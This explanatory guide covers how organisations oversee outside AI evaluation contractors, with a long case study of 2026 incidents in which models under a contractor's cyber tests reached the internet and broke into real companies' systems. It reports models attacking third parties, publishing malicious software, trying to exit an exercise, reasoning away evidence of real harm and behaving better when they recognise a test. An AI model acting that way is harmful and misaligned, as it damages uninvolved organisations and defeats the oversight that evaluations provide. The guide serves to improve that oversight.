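# How to oversee external AI evaluation contractors: outcome metrics, case-level review and joint inspection

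## Who hires outside AI evaluators and why their work is hard to check

In an external AI evaluation, an organisation other than the developer designs or runs a test of an AI model or its safeguards. The evaluator usually gives the model a series of questions or simulated situations and analyses its responses. Some evaluations measure dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or knowledge of the biology needed to make a weapon. Others test for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, developers may respond to the results by adding safeguards, disclosing a problem or postponing a release.

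The principal is the party that commissions an evaluation and has to judge its quality. AI companies, government bodies and buyers of AI systems all act as principals. The contractor is the outside organisation that does the work, including nonprofits that take no fee. Principals use contractors for their specialist knowledge and new ideas about how to probe a model, and because a developer that evaluates its own model has an obvious interest in a good result. The contractor's report shows the findings much better than it shows the care behind them, so overseeing a contractor means finding out how good the underlying work was.

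### One engagement from start to finish

The nonprofit research lab Transluce published the terms of one engagement in November 2026, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff work on site at OpenAI and assess the tests the company uses to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it). The pilot mainly covers the company's own tests. Contractors more often test a model directly, but the steps are much the same.

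The work begins with scoping, when the two sides agree on which models and risks the contractor will examine, for how long and with what access. Transluce gets a handful of models, at least one of them internal to OpenAI, with their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before answering). It also gets selected evaluations and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. A principal should examine the scope closely, because it limits the rest of the work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model and reduced its assessment, but then received four days. Under AEF-1, a standard of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

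Next, someone has to build the evaluation environment, which consists of the computers, the network and the simulated scenario the model will act in. For the Transluce pilot, OpenAI supplies the devices, infrastructure and computing power, and Transluce can bring some of its own tools. Elsewhere the contractor builds the environment, and the principal may never inspect it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over the infrastructure it runs on. In the African projects they studied, different organisations frequently held these two kinds of authority. Before the first run, a principal can check what the network connects to, what the model has permission to do and whether the scenario works as described. Faults at this step can do real damage, as the incidents involving the contractor Irregular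 showed in 2026.

The runs come next. A run is one attempt by the model at one task, and it produces a transcript, which is the full record of the model's inputs, reasoning, actions and results. A principal can watch runs as they happen, repeat some of them, or just count them.

When scoring, the contractor decides what each transcript shows. A simple program can check whether the model found a hidden password, but a person or a second AI model has to read the transcript to judge whether the model deceived anyone. Careless judgement is hard to detect, because a transcript that nobody read properly looks the same in the totals as one that a specialist cleared. The principal can check for it by rescoring a sample.

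Finally, the contractor writes its report. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions. Transluce has also promised to list what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. Readers outside the two organisations can usually see only the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information of this kind rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

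### Who the principals are

The most familiar principal is an AI company about to release a model. On 22 September 2026, for example, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US nonprofit, published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Such a company is both the principal and the developer of the model being tested. It has good reason to want accurate results, since it will answer for what the model does after release, but it also has a launch date to meet. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

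Government institutes also use contractors. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, then a unit of the Department of Commerce, made an agreement with Scale AI, a San Francisco company that mainly supplies training data. Scale became the first outside evaluator authorized to assess models on the institute's behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The institute and Scale would develop tests together, Scale would run them, and model developers would choose whether to share their results with the institute. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own costly testing operations.

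This division of labour both helps and hinders oversight. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues list easier oversight among the advantages of joint development, though it requires money and coordination. They say quality control is harder when a public body only funds a third party to develop tests alone. They add that interpreting a result correctly can require detailed knowledge of how the evaluation was developed. The US institute would have had that knowledge, but it had no assurance of seeing the results. A principal that helped to design a test also cannot tell from the design how carefully the contractor ran it.

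Buyers of AI systems are the last group that hires outside evaluators. In 2024, the US Department of Defense gave Scale AI a one-year contract to devise a way to test and evaluate the department's language models. Many other buyers rely on tests they did not commission. Inc. Russia reported that Vals AI, a startup that tests models on legal, financial and programming work, charges model developers, and that customers then use the results to choose a model. Vals keeps its tasks secret so that developers cannot train their models on the answers, but this also leaves buyers with less to check.

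### The sector in late 2026

Demand for outside evaluation rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of the largest US AI companies signed a voluntary accord. It commits the companies to internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls work, and a board committee to consider the auditors' reports, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Eastland notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord has no legal weight.

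Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more when, earlier in September, their chief executives backed embedded evaluators, outside staff who work inside the company. Anthropic began with the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly. On 16 November OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Researchers complained that the terms fell well short of the "employee-like access" OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised, and OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

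Outside AI evaluation organisations are small. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimates that there are a few dozen worldwide. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Funding is growing quickly. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Vals announced a $40 million funding round the same month, and had grown from eight employees to about 30 during the year.

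METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that a shortage of talent rather than money limits its hiring, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*; its advertised salaries ran up to $503,000. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examined the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group behind AEF-1, and found that the same names recur across organisations and that, with a few exceptions, the members share a common base of donors. Some donors work for the companies under test. In 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. A principal that wants a second opinion on a contractor's work therefore has few evaluators to choose from, and the one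 it chooses may well know the contractor.

### What the contractor knows and the principal does not

External evaluation is a clear case of what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) and knows more about its own conduct than the principal can observe. The contractor knows whether its staff read every transcript or skimmed a tenth of them, and whether they followed up an odd result or explained it away. The principal sees a report that might look the same either way. Care takes time and money, so a contractor that gains nothing visible from extra care has a reason to be less careful. A deadline is enough to make this happen, even if nobody is dishonest.

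Outside evaluators can publish their conclusions without disclosing weaknesses in how they reached them. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated and spent six days in total on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the volume of material forced them to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Readers know about these problems because the investigators chose to disclose them.

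AI evaluation often doesn't fit the textbook case, in which the principal (here, the AI company) wants careful work and the agent (the contractor) is tempted to cut corners. The companies set the time and the access, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that they "have all the bargaining power", so a rushed evaluation may be the company's fault. Not every company wants bad news, either. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that contractors who depend on continuing demand from AI companies may lean towards favourable assessments. A company that wants such assessments may read its contractor's work closely but correct only the errors that count against it.

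### Why "no problem found" is the hardest result to check

When a contractor reports a problem, it can hand over the evidence. The principal can read the transcript, see the model lie or break a rule, and perhaps repeat the run. A report that the contractor found nothing comes with no such evidence. Either the model has no problem or the search missed one, and the report looks the same in both cases.

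How much a clean report should reassure the principal depends on the evaluator's detection rate, the share of existing problems that it finds. The report itself does not give this rate. Suppose the principal believes before the test that a model has a 30% chance of a serious flaw, and the contractor never raises a false alarm. If the contractor detects such flaws 90% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance to about 4%. If it detects them 30% of the time, the chance is still about 23%, and if it did no work, the chance stays at 30%. In general, with a prior probability p and a detection rate d, the probability that the flaw is present despite a clean report is p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

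The principal can calculate part of the detection rate by asking for the number of runs. A behaviour that occurs independently in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 runs and a 5% chance of never appearing in 300. But the person or program scoring the runs must also notice the behaviour, and the principal cannot look up how often that happens. If the scorer notices it only half the time, the chance that it goes undetected in 100 runs rises from 37% to 61%.

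One example is a statement METR published on 31 August 2026, after several AI companies had discovered that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. METR (2026) wrote that it had made an "initial scan" of its evaluations and currently had no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and it promised a more detailed update. The wording is properly cautious, but METR could have written it after a quick keyword search or after a close reading of every transcript, which would justify very different degrees of confidence.

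Even a careful contractor can miss a problem it cannot see. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better during the test. The company may also have withheld important material. Better access helps. In its *june 2026 progress report* (2026), METR credited the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access for a statement bounding risk that needed none of the caveats of its previous projects.

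### When the right answer is available

To measure a contractor's detection rate, a principal needs ground truth, an independently known right answer to check each finding against. Sometimes it emerges later, when users run into a flaw in a released model that the contractor had cleared. The principal can then check the test transcripts for signs of the flaw. But this evidence comes late, and only for flaws that cause noticeable trouble. Judging the contractor by it can also be unfair, because a model may behave differently after release than it did during testing, even if the test was well run.

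In other cases the principal can plant known problems for the contractor to find. It might edit a transcript so that it contains a deception, or train a model to misbehave in a known way, and then count how many of these planted cases the contractor finds. This gives a detection rate directly, without waiting for an accident. The rate applies to the kinds of problems the principal thought to plant, which may be easier or harder to spot than those that arise on their own.

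Sometimes nobody ever finds out whether an evaluator was right. Apollo Research's task at OpenAI includes judging whether models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If Apollo concludes that they could not, a year without incidents will not prove it right, since the opportunity may not have come up or the model may have acted unnoticed. Planted cases can test Apollo's methods, but they cannot show whether its conclusion about a particular model is correct. The principal can only judge how much the contractor examined, what methods it used and how it reasoned.

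A principal can check a contractor's work in three main ways. An outcome metric is a total or rate that summarises many cases, such as problems found per engagement or turnaround time. Case-level review is the principal's own examination of individual runs, transcripts or reports. In joint inspection, the principal and the contractor examine the same thing together, such as an evaluation environment before the first run. Each method can be used with more or less oversight intensity, which means how often the principal checks, on how many cases and in what depth. Metrics generally take the least effort to collect. Case-level review and joint inspection take up the time of specialists, who are in short supply in this sector.

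## One contractor's fault at four AI companies in 2026

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations while taking cybersecurity tests built by one contractor, Irregular. The test environments should have been cut off from the internet, but a configuration error had left them connected, and for months nobody at Irregular or the four companies appears to have noticed. Anthropic then searched its records several times and published what it found each time, so the case gives a rare view of what a principal's checks had missed and how much more it found by looking harder.

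Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a Tel Aviv company that tests unreleased models for their potential use in cyberattacks. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that it was founded in 2023 and raised $80 million in 2025. The affected tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve hidden information. The models ran without the safeguards of released products because the tests are meant to measure what the underlying model can do. Anthropic acknowledged in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that this is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained.

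In one of the failures, Irregular's engineers invented a company for a scenario about a malicious employee, and its name matched a real internet domain. In the vast majority of runs, the models attacked the simulated company, as intended. In a handful, they found the real company online and attacked it instead, and Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database holding several hundred rows of the real company's live data. In a different exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. It stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

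### What anyone had checked beforehand

Anthropic has written more about its earlier checking than the other three companies have. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment itself. It monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the fact. In the spring it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but by its own account that effort missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all".

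Irregular also had checks. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that it typically looks up an invented company name to make sure no real firm or website uses it, but in this case the search missed an obscure domain. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of testing, which involves at least thousands of simulations on several models. Anthropic later reported that the runs that went wrong each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so one run could take up much of that time before anyone began to read it.

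Irregular argues that the incidents were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. It adds that ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what a model is supposed to do in a hacking test. Anthropic's figures are consistent with the incidents being this rare. Its first search found six bad runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. A random 1% sample would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of them.

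The fault was easier to find than these rates suggest. The attacks were rare, but the connection was open whether or not a model used it, so anyone who tested it from an affected machine before the first run could have found it. Anthropic lists careful validation of all internet access paths among the measures that could have helped. The test would need repeating whenever the setup changed, which happens often because Irregular varies the parameters between experiments, but it would still take far less work than reading transcripts.

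Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which now plans a clearer process for agreeing on each challenge's setup and assumptions with its customers. Perhaps each side assumed that the other had checked, although neither has said so. OpenAI (2026) said it would review how it identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees on scope, assesses requests for internet access and sets expectations for isolation and monitoring, which suggests that important terms had been loosely defined there too.

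The UK government's AI Security Institute also had an incident that summer, in a test that began on 25 July. It had deliberately given models internet access, and some of them went beyond what it had authorised. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within roughly an hour. The institute had the advantage of knowing that the connection was open and being able to watch it, but it still took three days to notice a problem. The first known incident at Irregular, in January, came to light in August.

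### How Anthropic found the incidents

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face during what it described as an internal evaluation. Irregular had no part in it. The accident prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own transcripts on 23 July for signs that Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and identified three incidents the next day. On 27 July it told Irregular and the three affected organisations.

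This first search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The three incidents accounted for six runs, four of them against the same company. Anthropic had held the evidence in its own files for up to three months and found it about a day after it started looking. It already had the access that outside evaluators usually complain they lack. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything, so it could not have relied on the victims to report the incidents.

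Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, so it relied on AI agents to search the transcripts, and they missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts for an independent review by METR. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model accidentally disabled its own target, which made the task impossible, and then tried eight times to leave the exercise. When that failed, it looked for other ways to finish and ended up inside a third party's machine. Anthropic considers the model's behaviour in this case the least worrying of the four. The incident still raises quite serious doubts about the contractor's quality, because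 the exercise could break and offered no working exit. Someone reading the transcript would have had reason to question the environment well before the model attacked anyone.

Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including everything from its Frontier Red Team (the group that tests its models for dangerous capabilities), many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and records from training. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

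This is only partly reassuring. Finding the four known incidents again is a weak test of the method, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The first stage would have missed a run that reached the internet without leaving a recognisable trace. The second stage depended on an AI model's judgement, and Anthropic found that one of its newer automated monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted that model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. The phrase "similar or worse severity" also does not rule out less severe incidents. In a separate check, Anthropic found that its own recent internal evaluations, like the contractor's, had various misconfigurations that models had made use of, though none led to a break-in elsewhere.

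### A second reading changed the diagnosis

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) On this view, the models had behaved more or less reasonably. The prompt had told them there was no internet, so they mistook the real systems they found for part of the simulation.

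By 31 August the company was describing a failure of operational security and two problems in the models' behaviour, which it detailed on 9 September. One was biased reasoning, meaning that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to finish a task.

Anthropic made this revision because it had changed how it examined the transcripts, not because of the fourth incident. Its main analysis covered the three incidents it had reported in July and used the same transcripts as before. In July it had largely accepted the models' written reasoning as a guide to what they believed. Afterwards it read that reasoning more thoroughly, studied the models' internal activity and ran resampling experiments, in which researchers restart a model from a chosen point in a transcript and change the evidence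 it is given.

The results for Mythos 5 were the most troubling. Making it clearer that the environment was not a simulation made the model more likely to acknowledge that real harm was possible, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of the model the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real than the original had been during the incident.

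Resampling also undermined one of the more hopeful findings from July. Anthropic had reported that the newest of the three models, an internal research model, stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, and had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. When researchers reran the episode, the model continued the attack in most of the new attempts. The July report had described the original run correctly, but that run was not typical of the model's behaviour.

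Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was a legitimate part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed on the basis of what Claude said. Its explanation of the incidents changed far more than their number, which rose from three to four, so anyone following only the count would have concluded that the first review was nearly right. The new explanation affects who has to fix what. An operational failure points to the environment and is therefore partly the contractor's responsibility, while reckless behaviour is the developer's. The new diagnosis is against Anthropic's own interest, which is a reason to take it seriously.

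Irregular had taken a different view in August, writing that the name-clash incident revealed nothing notable about any specific model's capabilities or behaviour, because the real site was poorly secured and most leading models could have exploited it. This may well be true of capabilities, but Anthropic's later tests suggest that it is wrong about behaviour. In a simulated exercise modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for two newer Claude models. Anthropic treats these figures with caution because behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to the real internet.

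Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so none of this clears Irregular. But it does weaken the reading in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), which treats the affair as a matter of supplier management and argues that a model behaving aggressively in what it takes for an exercise is only doing what the exercise required. By the time that piece appeared, Anthropic had published evidence that at least one model's belief that it was in an exercise was suspect.

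### One scenario or several?

Irregular, the contractor, and Anthropic, its best-documented client, disagree about how far the fault extended, and their statements cannot both be literally true. Irregular says the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario" and the companies' disclosures do not describe materially separate incidents. Anthropic says each of its three July incidents involved a different fictional scenario.

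A shared cause might reconcile them. A single configuration error could affect several scenarios that run on the same infrastructure, and Irregular's spokesperson has also used the broader phrase "evaluation-environment issue". But Irregular's written account examines only the name clash in detail. The name clash fits what OpenAI reported and one of Google's three break-ins, and Google's other two began with web searches for the same name. The clash does not explain why Mythos 5 published malicious software, or how the internal research model came to attack a company unconnected with its exercise.

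If one scenario was at fault, the contractor can withdraw it and carry on, but if the environment was at fault, every principal whose models ran there has to review those runs, whichever scenario they used. Anthropic's findings support the wider review. Irregular's rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 does not help settle the question, because outsiders cannot turn it into a count without the number of simulations, which Irregular did not publish.

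The companies also differ over blame. Meta cited "a misconfiguration by Irregular". OpenAI blamed a misconfigured testing environment. Anthropic described a misunderstanding on both sides and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Irregular attributed the choice of name to human error and wrote that internet access had been made available unintentionally, but it also argued that realistic tests sometimes require controlled access. That argument may be sound, but it is a weak defence of unintended access.

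### Criticism of Irregular's disclosure

At first, Irregular would not say whether companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had experienced the problem. On 7 August, a spokesperson told a reporter that the investigation was continuing and that there were "no current open issues", but did not clarify whether "issues" meant configuration errors or undisclosed break-ins (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

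Irregular published its own account a week later, and security specialists criticized it. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* noted that the account gave no total number of incidents, only words such as "several" and "a handful". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared root cause does not turn several incidents into one. He also found that Irregular had given three different explanations for the name clash: human oversight, the obscurity of the real domain, and people continually registering new domains. He argued that only one of these can be the operative cause, and Irregular's plan to recheck names before every run would directly address only the third.

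His broadest complaint was that an outside reader could not prove anything in the account wrong. It gave no dates for the corrective measures, named nobody responsible for them and set no criteria for judging whether they had worked. This is probably the most important criticism for a principal deciding whether to use the contractor again. Irregular listed sensible remedies, including more manual review of model behaviour and a dedicated team to challenge its own assumptions about containment. But a customer checking six months later whether Irregular had carried them out would have nothing to measure them against.

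Some of the other criticism is less convincing. Irregular called manual review of logs insufficient "though still necessary", which is consistent with its plan to do more of it, but The Record saw a possible contradiction. Irregular also states in its account that it ensured affected third parties were notified of the break-ins, whereas The Record reported that Irregular had not said whether they knew.

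Irregular did not answer The Record's questions about its findings. Its spokesperson Josef Laor gave the company's fullest public reply in September, saying that it had taken "immediate action" and that "all known issues on our end were remedied and resolved weeks ago", according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. He addressed whether the fault persisted, but the critics had mainly asked about other matters. Irregular has also promised a white paper on running such evaluations safely.

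### Seven weeks of disclosures

The public learned about the fault one company at a time, although Irregular says it had informed the relevant developers by the end of July.

| Company | How it learned of its incidents | When it confirmed them publicly | What it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own searches, from 23 July | 30 July; a fourth incident on 9 September | Four incidents in seven runs |
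| OpenAI | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August | A break-in at one website |
| Meta | From Irregular | 5 August | A break-in at one outside service |
| Google | From Irregular, late July | 18 September | Break-ins at three companies |

According to Anthropic's dates, it alerted Irregular on 27 July, although some coverage says that Irregular informed all four companies. Irregular told OpenAI two days later. The other three companies learned about break-ins by their own models because Anthropic had checked its transcripts and their shared contractor passed on the warning. Without that check, they might not have found out for some time. Sharing a contractor helped the warning spread, but it had also exposed all four companies to the same error.

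Google's break-ins happened in May. The company believed they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), and it confirmed them only after The Wall Street Journal reported on them. Google said that it had notified the authorities and made sure the three affected companies knew, and that the model had stopped in all three cases.

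Google's silence also makes Irregular's August account look worse. Irregular wrote that it had timed publication to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google had not commented by then, and Irregular later said the developers had known since July. Further down, the account refers accurately to "some of the relevant parties". A contractor may well be unable to name a client that has not come forward, but Irregular could have avoided suggesting that every relevant customer had commented, particularly to other principals trying to judge how widely the fault had spread.

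### METR's investigation

Anthropic announced on 9 September that it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and can speak to Anthropic employees, who have permission to share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

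METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026, though eight weeks from the announcement ended in early November. In late November, the list of updates on METR's website included two autumn reviews of Anthropic's August risk report but nothing on the break-ins. That list is incomplete, so the omission is weak evidence on its own, but news coverage up to early December mentions no such report either. METR did publish a study on 5 November of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that study as separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

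As these other projects show, the investigator, METR, is also one of Anthropic's regular outside evaluators, which is hard to avoid in so small a field. The investigation's scope may be a bigger limitation. The announced terms mention Anthropic's transcripts and employees but not Irregular's logs or staff. METR should be able to test whether Anthropic's revised diagnosis is correct, but it may be less able to establish how the connection came to be open, who should have checked it, and how many runs it affected at the other three companies.

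## Outcome metrics: judging a contractor by totals and rates

Anthropic had to search millions of transcripts to find out what its contractor's tests had done. Totals and rates take far less effort to collect, because every engagement produces dates, a number of runs and a list of findings. The table lists six metrics that a principal can compute for an evaluation contractor.

| Metric | What it rewards | How a contractor can improve it without better work |
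|---|---|---|
| Turnaround time | Speed and good organisation | Read fewer transcripts |
| Runs completed | Volume and reliable infrastructure | Repeat easy or nearly identical tasks |
| Problems found per engagement | A hard search | Split one problem into several, or report doubtful ones |
| Severity of problems found | Attention to serious risks | Rate its own findings more highly |
| Share of findings reproduced | Clear documentation and caution | Leave out rare behaviour |
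| Share of findings later borne out | Accuracy | Report only the obvious |

Turnaround time and the number of runs completed measure activity more than results. Irregular's open internet connection would not have changed either figure, so a principal watching only those two would have seen nothing wrong. *Outcome-Based Contracting in U.S. Government* (Finkenstadt and Cummins, 2026) describes early discussions in which US federal procurement staff similarly struggled to distinguish outcomes from performance metrics.

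Whether the principal can reproduce a finding is a better measure, but it penalises correct findings about rare behaviour, which may not reappear when the principal repeats the test. A contractor that expects this will report behaviour it can reliably reproduce.

None of the six metrics counts the problems a contractor missed, because that requires ground truth.

### The case for metrics

Metrics take little work to collect. A principal can get turnaround times from its own calendar and the number of runs from the logs, although reproducing findings takes more work because somebody has to repeat the runs.

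Totals and rates also cover all of a contractor's work, so they leave no unchecked work to neglect. This matters when the contractor can guess what the principal will inspect. In *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, Aobdia and Petacchi studied how large audit firms inspect their own staff's work. These inspections are often predictable, and audit teams concentrated their effort on the audits that the firm went on to inspect.

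A rate agreed in advance is also hard to change by arguing over individual cases, which protects both the contractor and the principal. A company that dislikes a finding can argue for weeks about how to read one transcript, but it has less room to dispute a total whose definition it accepted before the work began.

Finally, metrics leave the contractor free to choose its methods. A principal that prescribed every step would lose the new ideas it was partly paying for.

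Evidence on whether paying for results works is mixed. De Gruyter, Patouna and Carter's *Alternate Strategies for Incomplete Public Contracting* compared two contracts for the same housing support service in Kirklees, in northern England. One paid providers for activity and the other for what happened to the people they helped. The outcome-based contract cost £3,236 per person, compared with £4,856 for the activity-based one. It also raised the share of people who stayed off housing-related benefits by 6.15 percentage points and the share who entered work by 6.20 points. Its effects on earnings and time in work were small and not statistically significant.

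This is one service in one council, and results elsewhere are weaker. De Gruyter and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Bel and others, which found that performance-linked public contracts had a small positive effect on average, though it was not statistically significant, and that results were poorer in complex human services. They also describe well-documented gaming, in which providers pick the easiest clients ("creaming") and neglect the hardest ("parking"). An AI evaluator could similarly spend its time on the tasks most likely to produce a countable finding.

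Kirklees had the advantage that government benefit and tax records show whether somebody found a job, whichever provider helped them, whereas no such record exists of the flaws in an AI model.

### When to measure results and when to watch the work

Ouchi's *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979) is the classic account of when an organisation should control outputs and when it should control behaviour. The choice depends on whether the organisation can measure the output and whether it understands the process well enough to know which actions produce a good result.

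| | Process well understood | Process poorly understood |
|---|---|---|
| **Output measurable** | Apollo moon programme: control either | Fashion boutique: control output |
| **Output hard to measure** | Tin-can plant: control behaviour | Research laboratory: control neither; select people carefully |

Nobody can write rules for being a good boutique buyer, but the owner can track sales, profit margins and leftover dresses. In a tin-can plant, a supervisor who sees every machine and worker follow the right steps knows the cans are good without inspecting them. Apollo allowed control by either results or procedure, since everyone knew the steps and could see whether the astronauts came back. Ouchi would normally recommend the less expensive method, but a single failure would have been too damaging, so hundreds of ground controllers monitored every step.

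An AI evaluation contains work of several of these types. Isolating a test network is like Apollo: engineers know how to do it and can eventually tell whether it worked, but the principal can't risk learning of a failure from its results, so the principal should check the procedure. A hacking exercise with a hidden password resembles the boutique in how it is scored, because a program can count successes whatever method the contractor used. A search for unknown kinds of deception resembles the research laboratory, because nobody can specify the steps that will find them, and the output, especially a clean report, is hard to grade.

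For laboratories, Ouchi proposes recruiting people whose long professional training has given them the right values, and then relying on the habits of the profession. He calls this clan control, and notes that it works poorly with high turnover and with people from varied backgrounds. AI evaluation does not yet have much of a profession to rely on, because its standards are new and its organisations are growing fast. A principal that trusts a contractor's reputation is therefore probably trusting a few individuals.

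*Organizational Control*, an earlier study Ouchi co-wrote, suggests that managers don't have to choose only one form of control, though his table can make it seem that they do. Across five levels of hierarchy, measuring output and watching behaviour did not replace each other. Managers measured output when they needed to show legitimate evidence of performance, and watched behaviour when they understood how the work produced its results. AI companies have boards, regulators and the public to satisfy, so they may collect metrics because they need something to show, whether or not the metrics help them judge the contractor.

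### How many models it takes to tell two contractors apart

Suppose 10% of models have a certain serious problem. A good contractor detects it 90% of the time and a mediocre one 60% of the time, and neither raises false alarms. The good contractor will report the problem in 9% of the models it tests and the mediocre one in 6%. Their detection rates differ by 30 percentage points, but their reporting rates differ by only 3, because 90% of the models don't have the problem.

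A principal that wants to tell these two rates apart at the usual statistical standard (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference) needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.09 × 0.91 + 0.06 × 0.94] / 0.03²

models per contractor, or about 1,200 each. At 20 models a year, that would take 60 years. Extra runs on the same model do not solve this, since a thousand runs on one model still give information about one model.

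The principal needs fewer models if both contractors test the same ones. If the contractors' misses are independent, about 360 models are enough, each tested twice. If the principal knows in advance that every model has the problem, it can compare the detection rates of 90% and 60% directly and needs only about 32 models per contractor. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from not knowing which models have the problem.

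These figures also hold only if the contractors receive equally risky models and never report a problem that isn't there. If 15% of the mediocre contractor's models had the problem, it would report 9% and look as good as its rival. If it instead raised false alarms on 4% of sound models, it would report problems in 9.6% of models and look better than its rival. Judging contractors by the number of problems they report can therefore reward careless work, so a principal should check at least a sample of the findings before using the count.

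Metrics are much more useful for common events than for rare ones. A principal can quickly learn that one contractor delivers late in half its engagements, or that a third of its findings fail to reproduce.

### Why rewarding speed can reduce care

So far we have assumed that the contractor behaves the same way whether or not the principal is counting. In practice, it will respond to whatever the principal rewards. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard economic analysis of that response. It models an agent that divides its effort among several tasks, some of which the principal can measure.

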